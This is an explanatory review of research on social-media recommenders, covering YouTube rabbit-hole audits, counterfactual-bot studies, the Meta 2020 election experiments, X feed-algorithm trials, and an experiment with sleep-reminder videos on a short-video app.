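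How far a post will spread is also hard to predict. Narayanan cites a 2016 study in which the best model explained no more than half the variation in retweet counts, hardly better than a model that ignored a tweet's content and used only information about who posted it. On TikTok, an account's most viewed video gets on average 64 times as many views as its median one. In Narayanan's own simulation of a post spreading through a network, cutting the chance that people saw it by 10 percent barely changed its reach, but a 20 percent cut reduced its reach tenfold. These numbers are only illustrative, but a company could easily misjudge the effect of a small change to such a system.

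Narayanan also argues that the model gets credit and blame for effects that have other causes. Social media companies employ hundreds of psychologists, but their expertise is useful mainly for designing the interface. Little of it goes into the algorithms, which look for patterns in behavior. Stray and colleagues agree that the effects of social media depend on more than which posts are selected, including how the app displays them and the controls it offers. What creators post also matters. A former social media producer for Fox News said its staff deliberately posted divisive material because it drew comments. A ranking model can promote such posts only if somebody makes them, and people make more of them when the model's weights reward comments.

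These are good reasons to doubt that a recommender can steer a particular person toward a particular end, but they are weaker evidence against influence in general. Likes and comments are rare, but every video a person sees produces a watch time. Narayanan himself calculates that four years of TikTok use at an hour a day would leave over half a million viewing records for one person. A low engagement rate can also be a large improvement. A recommender that raises the rate from 0.5 to 1 percent doubles the number of responses, even though 99 in 100 recommendations still get none.

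Rare events also become predictable in large numbers. If 1,000 people each have a 1 percent chance of liking a post, the number of likes will usually fall between 7 and 13. Among a million such people, it will usually fall between about 9,900 and 10,100. Narayanan accepts this, and thinks recommenders are most powerful, and sometimes dangerous, in their aggregate effects. His main worry is that they weaken institutions such as journalism and science by rewarding popularity over accuracy. Gamba and colleagues also emphasize that recommenders help decide which creators can make a living and which topics circulate.

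### Small effects and billions of people

Vendrov and Nixon's estimate of the harm illustrates how small effects can add up. They estimated that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of use annually. If people's well-being during that time were 1 percent lower than it would be with an aligned recommender, they calculated, the loss would be 1 million quality-adjusted life years annually, each equal to a year of life in full health.

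The time spent is roughly known, but the 1 percent is a guess that they thought "seems conservative". They said the total might be 100 times larger or smaller. A total 100 times larger would be 100 million QALYs, equal to the years spent, so either the time on these services would have to be worth nothing, or the harm would have to extend into the rest of people's lives.

The number of people a recommender reaches also doesn't determine whether its effect is good or bad. Shah objected that without a clear problem to fix, nobody knows whether a given change to a recommender would help or hurt. If a change is equally likely to raise or lower well-being by 1 percent, the expected benefit is zero however many people use the recommender.

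Daily effects can be added up over years only if they last. Suppose a feed moves someone's opinion by 0.01 points a day on a 100-point scale. If none of the change fades, it reaches 3.65 points after a year. If 1 percent of the accumulated change fades each day, it levels off at 1 point. If half fades each day, it never exceeds 0.02 points. The daily push is the same in each case, so a study that measures opinions only on the day of exposure cannot distinguish the three cases.

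To support the claim that small effects add up, researchers would need to follow people for months, compare them with others who had a different feed, and measure something outside the app. They would also need to check whether people moved in the same direction, because a feed that pushed half its users to the left and half to the right could leave the average unchanged. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 1-point shift takes about 10,000 people in each group. Detecting a 0.02-point shift takes about 25 million in each group, which only the companies could manage.

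Even an experiment of that size would miss some effects because, as Narayanan points out, harms to a whole society also reach the control group. If a feed damages a country's newspapers, the control group loses them too, as do people who have never opened the app. A company could change the feed only in some regions, but there are few regions and they differ in many other ways, so only a large effect would stand out.

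## Does YouTube's recommender lead people to more extreme videos?

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She described how videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to recommendations of white supremacist rants, Hillary Clinton's videos to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging to ones about ultramarathons. Hers is the best-known version of the rabbit-hole hypothesis, which holds that YouTube's recommender shows people increasingly extreme videos and so makes their views more extreme. This mattered because, according to YouTube, recommendations accounted for 70 percent of watch time.

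*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the rabbit hole, in which a recommender leads people to more extreme videos, from the filter bubble, in which it mostly shows people views they already hold. Someone who likes moderately conservative videos could be in a filter bubble but not a rabbit hole if the feed kept offering moderately conservative videos.

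Most studies have found that YouTube's recommender somewhat favors videos that match people's existing views, but have found little evidence that it leads them to more extreme ones. Nearly all of these studies concern political videos watched on desktop computers in the United States, and many cover only the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender to reduce what it called borderline content. YouTube claimed that the changes halved the time people spent watching such content through recommendations. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) pointed out that nobody outside the company had checked this claim against data on what people watched.

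### Why early studies disagreed

The first large study seemed to support Tufekci. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) analyzed more than 72 million comments on videos from 349 channels. People consistently moved from milder to more extreme channels, and a large share of those who followed the alt-right, a white nationalist movement, had earlier followed milder channels.

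But this evidence comes from tracing the histories of people who already comment on extreme videos, so it doesn't show what share of milder channels' commenters end up there. Suppose 1,000 people comment on alt-right videos and 600 of them came from milder channels. If those milder channels have 100,000 commenters, only 0.6 percent moved on to alt-right videos. Comments also don't show whether a person found a channel through a recommendation, a search or a link from a friend.

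Researchers then tried to isolate the recommender with sock-puppet audits, in which automated accounts watch chosen videos and record what the platform recommends. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 such accounts. Each account watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five political positions ranging from very left to very right. The researchers recorded the account's homepage, then followed the up-next recommendation (the video that autoplay would start) 20 times in a row.

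To rate the videos, they looked at who had shared them on Twitter:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

R and L are the numbers of well-known right-wing and left-wing accounts those people followed. If R is 30 and L is 10, the slant is 0.5. A video with a slant of 0.6 or higher counted as very right.

The recommendations followed the account's politics. The first video on the homepage was very right for 65.5 percent of the very-right accounts and very left for 58 percent of the very-left ones. Very-right accounts also received 37 percent more very-right recommendations at the end of the trail than at the start, while very-left accounts had no steady rise in very-left recommendations. But the videos themselves hardly became more extreme. The average slant of the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, and the average for very-left videos watched by very-left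 accounts went from −0.75 to −0.79.

Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had labeled as problematic, a broad list that includes QAnon, white identity, socialist and religious conservative channels. These made up 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 percent at the tenth, and about 36 percent of the accounts came across at least one. These percentages are consistent, because if each of 20 recommendations has a 2 percent chance of being problematic, 33 percent of accounts (1 − 0.98²⁰) would come across at least one. Both measures describe the same trails, but the problem looks more widespread when measured by the share of accounts than by the share of recommendations.

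An account that always plays the next recommended video shows what YouTube would recommend to someone who never chooses their own videos. Few people watch that way, and few watch 100 political videos in a row.

### What panels of real viewers showed

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) uses the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, so most of its data predates YouTube's changes. All news made up only 11 percent of viewing. Far-right channels' share of all watch time grew from 0.17 percent in 2016 to 0.30 percent in 2019, while the number of people who mainly watched them fell slightly. The share for "anti-woke" channels, which define themselves mostly by opposing progressive social movements, grew from 0.31 to 1.02 percent.

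In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the beginning, and longer sessions contained proportionally fewer of them. If the recommender were pulling people to the far right, these videos should have become more common as a session went on. Most sessions also left little time for such a shift, since 80 percent consisted of a single video.

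In the same records, the page people had open just before a far-right video was another YouTube video 36 percent of the time, a page outside YouTube 41 percent, the YouTube homepage 8 percent and a search 6 percent. Hosseinmardi and colleagues count only the first as a possible recommendation, but a recommender also chooses the videos on the homepage. Recommendations could therefore account for up to 44 percent of far-right views. The equivalent figure for mainstream left-leaning videos is 51 percent, so far-right channels don't seem to have depended unusually heavily on recommendations. People who mostly watched far-right channels on YouTube were also three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right news sites.

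These records can't show what YouTube recommended and the viewer ignored. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues collected both. They had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension that logged every YouTube video they watched and the recommendations next to it, for a median of 133 days in the second half of 2020. They sorted channels into "extremist" ones, "alternative" ones that try to make discredited views respectable, mainstream media and everything else. Then they defined a rabbit hole by four conditions and applied them one after another:

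| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It was a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1 percent of participants reached an extremist channel in this way. Most viewing of such channels came from people who had sought them out. Subscribers to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93 percent of views of alternative videos, and 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist ones. But the small group who watched alternative videos were in a strong filter bubble, since 48 percent of the recommendations beside those videos pointed to other alternative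 videos.

If the 3 percent figure held for all of YouTube's roughly 250 million users in the United States, 7.5 million people would have gone down a rabbit hole in under five months. This is a rough extrapolation from a sample that misses phones, and it can include mild cases. Joe Rogan's podcast is on the list of alternative channels and accounted for 22 percent of the time participants spent on them, so one recommended Rogan interview could count as a rabbit hole. But the strict definition excludes everyone who had already subscribed, including those who subscribed because of an earlier recommendation.

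The audits and the panels conflict less than their headlines suggest. Yesilada and Lewandowsky concluded in *Systematic review* (2022) that YouTube's recommender can help lead people to problematic content. Haroon and colleagues' accounts reached such content by following recommendations blindly, but Chen, Nyhan and colleagues found that few real people did. Neither result shows what the same person would have watched if they had chosen differently, which a causal estimate requires.

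### Bots that copy a real person

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem with a new kind of audit in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. A counterfactual bot is an automated account that copies a real user's viewing history and then follows only the recommendations. Comparing it with a second bot that keeps copying the same user shows how the user's own path differs from the recommended one.

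The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the market research company Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers took the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos and drew 24,871 stretches of 120 consecutive videos from their records. Only about 1 percent of these histories showed heavy far-right viewing, so the researchers oversampled them. In 32 of the final 125 histories, which they call focal users, the news was almost all centrist, and in the other 93 it was mostly far-right. They divided those 93 by level of far-right viewing into low (35), medium (41) and high (17) groups.

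For each focal user, four bots logged in to separate YouTube accounts and watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. For the next 60 videos, one bot, the control, kept following the person's real viewing history, while the other three each followed a rule. Because YouTube can respond differently to identical accounts, Hosseinmardi and colleagues aimed to run every set three times, and they averaged 2.61 runs. That gave 1,304 trajectories of 120 videos.

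They scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, with negative numbers for the left and positive ones for the right. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.08. Anything within 0.08 of zero counted as center, scores from 0.08 to 0.16 as right, and higher scores as far right. The estimate for each rule is

preference = partisanship of the person's own path − partisanship of the recommended path

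If the person's next videos averaged 0.15 and the bot's averaged 0.10, the result would be 0.05, meaning the person's own choices were further to the right than the videos YouTube recommended. A rabbit hole would give a negative result.

| Rule | What the bot clicked | Estimate | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up next | The first video in the sidebar | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar | One of the top 30 sidebar videos | 0.016 | 0.20 |
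| Random homepage | One of the top 15 homepage videos | 0.047 | 0.59 |

All three are positive and statistically significant. On average, following the recommendations led to less partisan videos than those the person had actually watched, and the homepage was the most moderate source.

These estimates are regression constants, not averages across all users. The gap also depended on what the person had watched in the first 60 videos. For the up-next rule, it grew by about 0.003 for each far-right video and shrank by about 0.001 for each centrist one. For a person with 40 far-right and 20 centrist videos, the predicted gap is 0.029 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.129, or 1.6 standard deviations. For 60 centrist videos, the same sum gives −0.031, but the published coefficients are rounded too heavily to show that YouTube nudged centrists slightly to the right, and the differences for centrists were small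 in the direct comparison. The regressions explained only 3 to 7 percent of the variation, so individual paths differed a great deal from these predictions.

The rabbit-hole hypothesis also predicts that recommended videos become more extreme the longer somebody follows the recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this by adding the number of videos since the split to the regression. They report an effect of 0.000 per video, not distinguishable from zero for any rule. A true effect just under 0.0005 would also round to 0.000 but would add up to nearly 0.03 over 60 videos, so the result is better evidence against a fast drift toward extreme videos than against a slow one.

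They also checked whether YouTube's recommender overreacts when somebody watches several far-right videos in quick succession. In their earlier panel study, people who watched four far-right videos in a session went on to watch about 31 seconds more of such videos per day than similar people, but they could not tell whether the recommender or a new interest was responsible. In the bot study, the gap between the person's path and the recommended one widened after such bursts, and bots with the same burst in their history drifted back toward the center. This points to a new interest rather than the recommender.

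Results were similar for people who mostly watched far-left channels, for bots that subscribed to their person's three favorite channels, and for a score that measured hostility to established institutions instead of partisanship.

### How quickly YouTube forgets

Critics also complain that YouTube keeps recommending extreme videos to people who have lost interest in them. To test this, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had each bot follow the viewing history of one of 44 far-right viewers for 30 or 120 videos, then switch to a centrist viewer's history.

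Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar's recommendations were indistinguishable from those a centrist would get, however long the far-right history was. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90, and it adjusted more slowly when the far-right history was longer.

Watching 30 videos takes three days for someone who watches ten a day and a month for someone who watches one. The test also assumes the person has already changed what they watch, so it doesn't show whether an occasional far-right video on the homepage draws back someone who is trying to stop. That would probably matter more to that person than the average does.

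### What the bots cannot show

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that individual preferences mostly determine what people watch, and that recommendations play "if anything, a moderating role". The first claim is harder to establish than the second, because many of the panel members' clicks in the control path were on videos YouTube had recommended.

Suppose a sidebar lists 30 videos, three of them far right. A bot that picks at random will choose a far-right video 10 percent of the time. A person who always picks one will watch only far-right videos, and the method attributes the whole difference to the person's preferences. Yet that person might never have found those videos without the sidebar. The method compares choosing among recommendations with accepting them passively, so it doesn't measure how viewing would change if YouTube had no recommender.

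The design also takes each person's tastes as given. If earlier recommendations helped form those tastes, as in simulated feedback loops where interests narrow with every click, that influence would count as preference. The study by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues has the same problem. People's scores on a 2018 survey of hostile sexism strongly predicted how much alternative and extremist content they watched two years later, but YouTube could already have affected those scores.

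Nobody can rerun the experiment on YouTube as it was before 2019. Older panel data gives some reassurance about that period, because far-right viewing did not build up within sessions, but it can't show what YouTube was recommending. The bot experiment also provides little evidence about phones, since the histories came from desktop browsers, or about Shorts, YouTube's feed of short vertical videos. The bots compressed months of human activity into two or three days. The study measures only exposure, because bots have no opinions.

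A score that only measures whether videos lean left or right would miss other harms. A recommender could send people to moderate politics and still promote dangerous diets or videos that upset children. *AutoLike* (2025), a paper on auditing social media feeds, describes a study by Nigatu and colleagues that combined interviews with sock puppets. The study found that YouTube in Ethiopia could recommend sexual content even to people who had searched for something harmless, such as a TV show.

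### Giving real viewers different recommendations

Bots can't show whether videos change people's opinions, so Liu and colleagues recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments on a website they had built to look like YouTube. In the first three, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four real YouTube recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched for one group, and two did for the other. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with a randomly chosen side. Each person answered questions about the issue a week before watching and again afterward, which gave a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

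The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose conservative ones 12 points more often. The slant sometimes changed how long people stayed, too. In one study, moderates who started with a liberal video spent 7.3 minutes longer on the site, while in another, moderates who started with a conservative video spent 4.9 minutes less. Both effects are large compared with the average visit of 23 minutes. The decrease suggests that a company maximizing watch time would not always gain from a more slanted feed.

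Opinions barely moved. The only two significant effects on policy opinions were in the same minimum-wage study, where conservatives became 0.03 points more conservative and moderates who started with a conservative video became 0.05 points more conservative. The other effects were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments were large enough to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. If 16 percent of people moved one step on every five-point question, the average would shift by 0.04.

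This is good evidence that a somewhat more slanted feed doesn't have a large immediate effect, but the groups differed only modestly in what they watched. People chose at most four videos after the first, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is at most a quarter to half of one video. Which side the opening video took had a larger effect on moderates, at least when slanted recommendations followed it. Videos can evidently persuade people a little, but the slanted recommender didn't change the mix of videos enough to have much effect.

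The fourth experiment was closer to a rabbit hole. Its 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect on participants' opinions. Almost 90 percent of them said they had learned something new, but there was no sign that the type of sequence affected how much they learned.

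Liu and colleagues chose these issues partly because it would have been unethical to show people white nationalist or anti-vaccine videos, the cases that worried critics most. They also note that they did not personalize recommendations to each viewer's history, and that their results do not rule out effects from months of use or on a small, susceptible group. The last limitation is serious for any study that reports averages. If 1 percent of viewers moved by 0.5 points, half the length of the scale, the average would rise by 0.005, a quarter of the smallest shift the experiments could reliably detect.

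### Short-video feeds

On TikTok and YouTube Shorts, viewers swipe to the next video instead of choosing from a sidebar. A counterfactual bot would be less informative there, because the viewing history it copied would have come almost entirely from the feed and so would not be independent of the recommender.

Researchers have therefore mostly relied on sock puppets. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and Aldahoul (2025) ran 323 audit experiments with accounts located in Texas, New York and Georgia and seeded the accounts with partisan videos. The accounts viewed about 394,000 videos between April and November 2024. The recommendations favored Republican content in all three states, even after the researchers accounted for likes, views, shares, comments and followers. Content hostile to the other party explained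 most of the skew. This finding doesn't show a rabbit hole, since a feed can favor one party without becoming more extreme over time.

*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) first had TikTok accounts passively watch large numbers of left-leaning or right-leaning election videos, but this was not enough to make their recommendations meaningfully partisan. Haroon and colleagues' YouTube accounts had needed only 100 videos, watched for 30 seconds each. According to *AutoLike*, an analysis of data from real TikTok users found that 30 to 50 percent of the videos they saw were personalized, and that liking videos and following accounts affected this the most. An audit whose accounts only watch videos could therefore miss political personalization that a real user would trigger, while one whose accounts like every partisan video could exaggerate it.

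Researchers have studied how topics change along a chain of recommendations on Shorts. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, compared videos by their key frames and by captions generated from those frames. They found that topics shifted consistently and that the recommendations behaved differently for politically sensitive subjects than for general ones. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) sorts recommended videos into politics, entertainment and other subjects, because earlier research suggested that Shorts often favors entertainment. A chain that moves from a war to a dance clip goes in the opposite direction from the one Tufekci feared, but it might still matter, for example if people who want news find it harder to get.

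The results of such audits may also not last. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites a re-examination of earlier TikTok audits, which reports "Poor Reproducibility and Short-term Validity of Findings" in its title. Companies constantly retrain these feeds, so an audit from the 2024 election may already be out of date.

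## What happens when people are randomly given a different feed?

The people in Liu and colleagues' YouTube experiments watched videos on an imitation site. Other researchers have changed people's real feeds, choosing at random who gets the new feed, and tracked everyone for days or weeks. These experiments reliably change what people see, and often how long they stay on the platform. Political opinions mostly haven't changed, but they did in two experiments on X.

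### Meta's 2020 election experiments

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and a group of outside academics ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis and took no payment, and Meta could not block publication (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*). The first four papers came out in July 2023, and Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* covers each one.

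In the best-known experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram volunteers a chronological feed for three months in place of the usual algorithmic one. These volunteers spent much less time on both platforms and were less active there. According to the abstract, the chronological feed contained more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The volunteers' positions on issues, political knowledge and affective polarization (hostility toward the other party) did not change significantly.

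Two related Facebook experiments had similar results. Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and another team removed reshared posts. Neither change shifted political attitudes (summarized in the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*). Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, took the four papers as evidence that adjusting news feeds can depolarize people only to a limited extent.

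In 2024 critics objected that Meta had used emergency ranking measures during part of the study. The company had introduced them around the election to slow false claims of voter fraud, and they reduced the misinformation in the control group's algorithmic feed. The finding that a chronological feed contains more untrustworthy content may therefore not hold for Facebook's usual algorithm. The measures could also have hidden an effect on attitudes, if the usual algorithm does more harm than the emergency version.

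Because Meta assigned the feeds at random, the study is still a fair comparison between a chronological feed and the algorithm as it ran that autumn. The objection is to applying its results more broadly. Allcott and colleagues, who worked on the same project, had already cautioned that they did not know what their experiment would have found in a different year or outside an election.

### Paying people to leave

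Allcott and colleagues tested the much larger change of removing the feed altogether. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Because both groups were offered money to take a break, the experiment measures the effect of five more weeks away.

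Most of the paid group kept to the deal, and the share using the platform on a given day fell from about 90 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. People in the control group spent about 43 minutes a day in the Facebook app. Those who left Facebook spent roughly 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 more on other social apps and 1 more on news apps, so only about a quarter of the lost time went to apps the researchers tracked. Among people who left Instagram, over half of the lost time did.

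Leaving Facebook reduced an index of political participation by 0.167 standard deviations, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Turnout did not change, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

People who left Facebook also became worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by about 0.1 standard deviations. For comparison, college graduates outscored other people on this test by 0.54 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook may have made people slightly better at recognizing misinformation, but that effect was not statistically significant.

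Affective polarization fell by 0.031 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.062 to just below zero. This would normally count as significant because the interval excludes zero, but it did not meet the stricter standard the researchers had committed to in advance. They tested eight main outcomes, and eight independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34) even if there were no real effects.

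The effect on voting missed the same standard more narrowly. Allcott and colleagues scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, equivalent to 1.3 of every 100 participants switching from Trump to Biden. That would be a big effect in a close election, but the evidence for it is weak, and leaving Instagram had no such effect.

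An experiment before the 2018 midterm elections found that leaving Facebook reduced polarization on issues by 0.10 standard deviations. The 2020 experiment was far larger and ruled out any effect above 0.04. Allcott and colleagues suggest the results may differ because people see so much politics elsewhere during a presidential campaign that Facebook matters less, or because the two surveys asked about different kinds of issues.

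### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, run without the company's help. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed, so the researchers paid people to stay on one or the other. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, and 4,965 completed the study after about seven weeks.

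Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the default algorithmic feed and 24 percent used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, so they could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on for chronological users and off for algorithmic users.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed:

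| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm added some conservative posts, but its biggest political change was to cut posts from news organizations by more than half. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average.

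People who switched the algorithm on became more conservative on several current issues, while people who switched it off did not change significantly on any of them. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, from people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
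| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. When Gauthier and colleagues combined every question about policies and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. That shift would take someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. The change seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

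The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests this is because opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

Most participants reported their own compliance, and about 85 percent said they had mostly or always used the assigned feed. Gauthier and colleagues also warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone, so the emergency-measures problem is not limited to Meta. They studied X in the summer of 2023, before Elon Musk endorsed Trump and the company replaced its ranking model.

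### Moving hostile posts up or down

The X experiment compared two whole feeds, which differ in many ways at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of only one kind of post. A browser extension intercepted each participant's algorithmic X feed, and a language model scored every political post on eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for undemocratic practices or opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of the eight signs counted as hostile. The extension then reordered the feed before the participant saw it, which added about three seconds to the first load for everyone, including the control groups.

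The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who already saw a fair amount of politics on X. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, and the first three were a baseline. For some people, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the feed, so they saw 91 percent fewer of them than a control group did. For others, it inserted hostile posts that matched their politics, which increased the number they saw by 23 percent.

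People rated their feelings toward the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Northeastern Global News reports shifts of about 2 points in each direction for the version *Science* published in 2025. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts to three years or more of the long-run rise in hostility between the parties. This comparison can mislead because the long-run rise has lasted, while nobody knows whether the experimental shifts did. Surveys inside the feed also showed changes of about 4 to 5 points out of 100 in anger and sadness, but these had disappeared by the final survey.

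Oddly, a 23 percent rise in hostile posts had about as much effect as a 91 percent cut. The similarity may be due to chance, since the intervals are wide enough that the two effects could differ several-fold. If it is real, people might react more strongly to extra hostility than to its absence, or to posts from their own side than to hostile posts in general.

The researchers found no significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent, and concluded that a company could reduce hostility with little harm to its business. The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The repost rate was 0.46 percent in the group with fewer hostile posts and 0.74 percent in its control group, and even that gap of more than a third was not significant. An experiment that cannot detect a gap that large could not detect a 1 percent loss of engagement, which would matter a lot to a company that celebrates gains of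 0.15 percent.

Hostile posts changed feelings toward the other party, but X's algorithm as a whole did not. One possible reason is that the algorithm brings in more activists but also much more entertainment, so people may not see much more hostility. Gauthier and colleagues also combined feelings toward the parties with party identification in a single measure, which may be harder to move than a thermometer rating taken the day after.

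### Why switching on and switching off can differ

An algorithmic feed can keep affecting what people see after they return to a chronological one, because they still follow the accounts they added while using it. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists.

Suppose somebody follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day, or 100 posts a day in total. The algorithm shows them a few activists they like, and they follow three who each post ten times a day. When they switch back to a chronological feed, they still follow those three, so 30 of its 130 daily posts, or 23 percent, come from activists.

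The data fit this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues looked at what each participant's chronological feed would contain at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60 percent) higher among people who had switched the algorithm on than among people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes. Facebook and Instagram users had been on algorithmic feeds long before 2020, so a chronological feed tested only what happens when the algorithm stops. If the algorithm had already shaped whom people followed and what they thought, three months without it might change little. The same reasoning implies that leaving a platform entirely should have more effect, because it cuts off the followed accounts too. The evidence on this is mixed. The 2018 experiment found less polarization,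 but the much larger 2020 one did not.

The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the people who had chosen each feed. Those who had chosen X's chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news than those who had stayed with the default algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also differ in ways that surveys did not record, such as a desire for control, and they may react differently when they get one. To separate the two explanations, researchers could put people on the algorithmic feed for several weeks, return them all to a chronological one, and restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half. If opinions drifted back only in that half, the followed accounts would be the cause.

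### The sleep reminder that kept people awake

A feed experiment can also change the recommender itself. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps, which has over 400 million daily users. For a week in spring 2022, the app promoted videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the videos' ranking scores for a random 10 percent of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder.

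The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 percent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the second. The reminder was at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user is offered in a day. Use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75 percent in the group eligible for the bonus, and total use rose by 2.18 percent. By comparison, Luo and colleagues cite studies in which removing Facebook or its algorithm altogether reduced use and engagement by roughly 20 to 50 percent.

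After the campaign ended, total use remained about 1 percent higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders accidentally corrected errors in the recommender's estimates of what people liked. If it had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos, it rarely showed them any, so it never collected the data that would have corrected the error. The reminder made it show them one. When those people watched, the recommender updated its estimates of their interests and kept showing them related videos after the bonus had ended.

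The other possibility is that the videos changed the viewers rather than the recommender. A charming message from a famous actor could work as an advertisement for celebrity content or for the app. To tell these apart, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people play

Suppose an app offers someone 100 sports videos and they play 30. If the recommender learns that they like sports, it might offer 110, and they would play 33 at the same 30% rate. If an advertisement has instead made them more interested in sports, they might play 33 of the original 100. Plays rise in the first case because the app supplies more sports videos, and in the second because the viewer wants to watch more of them.

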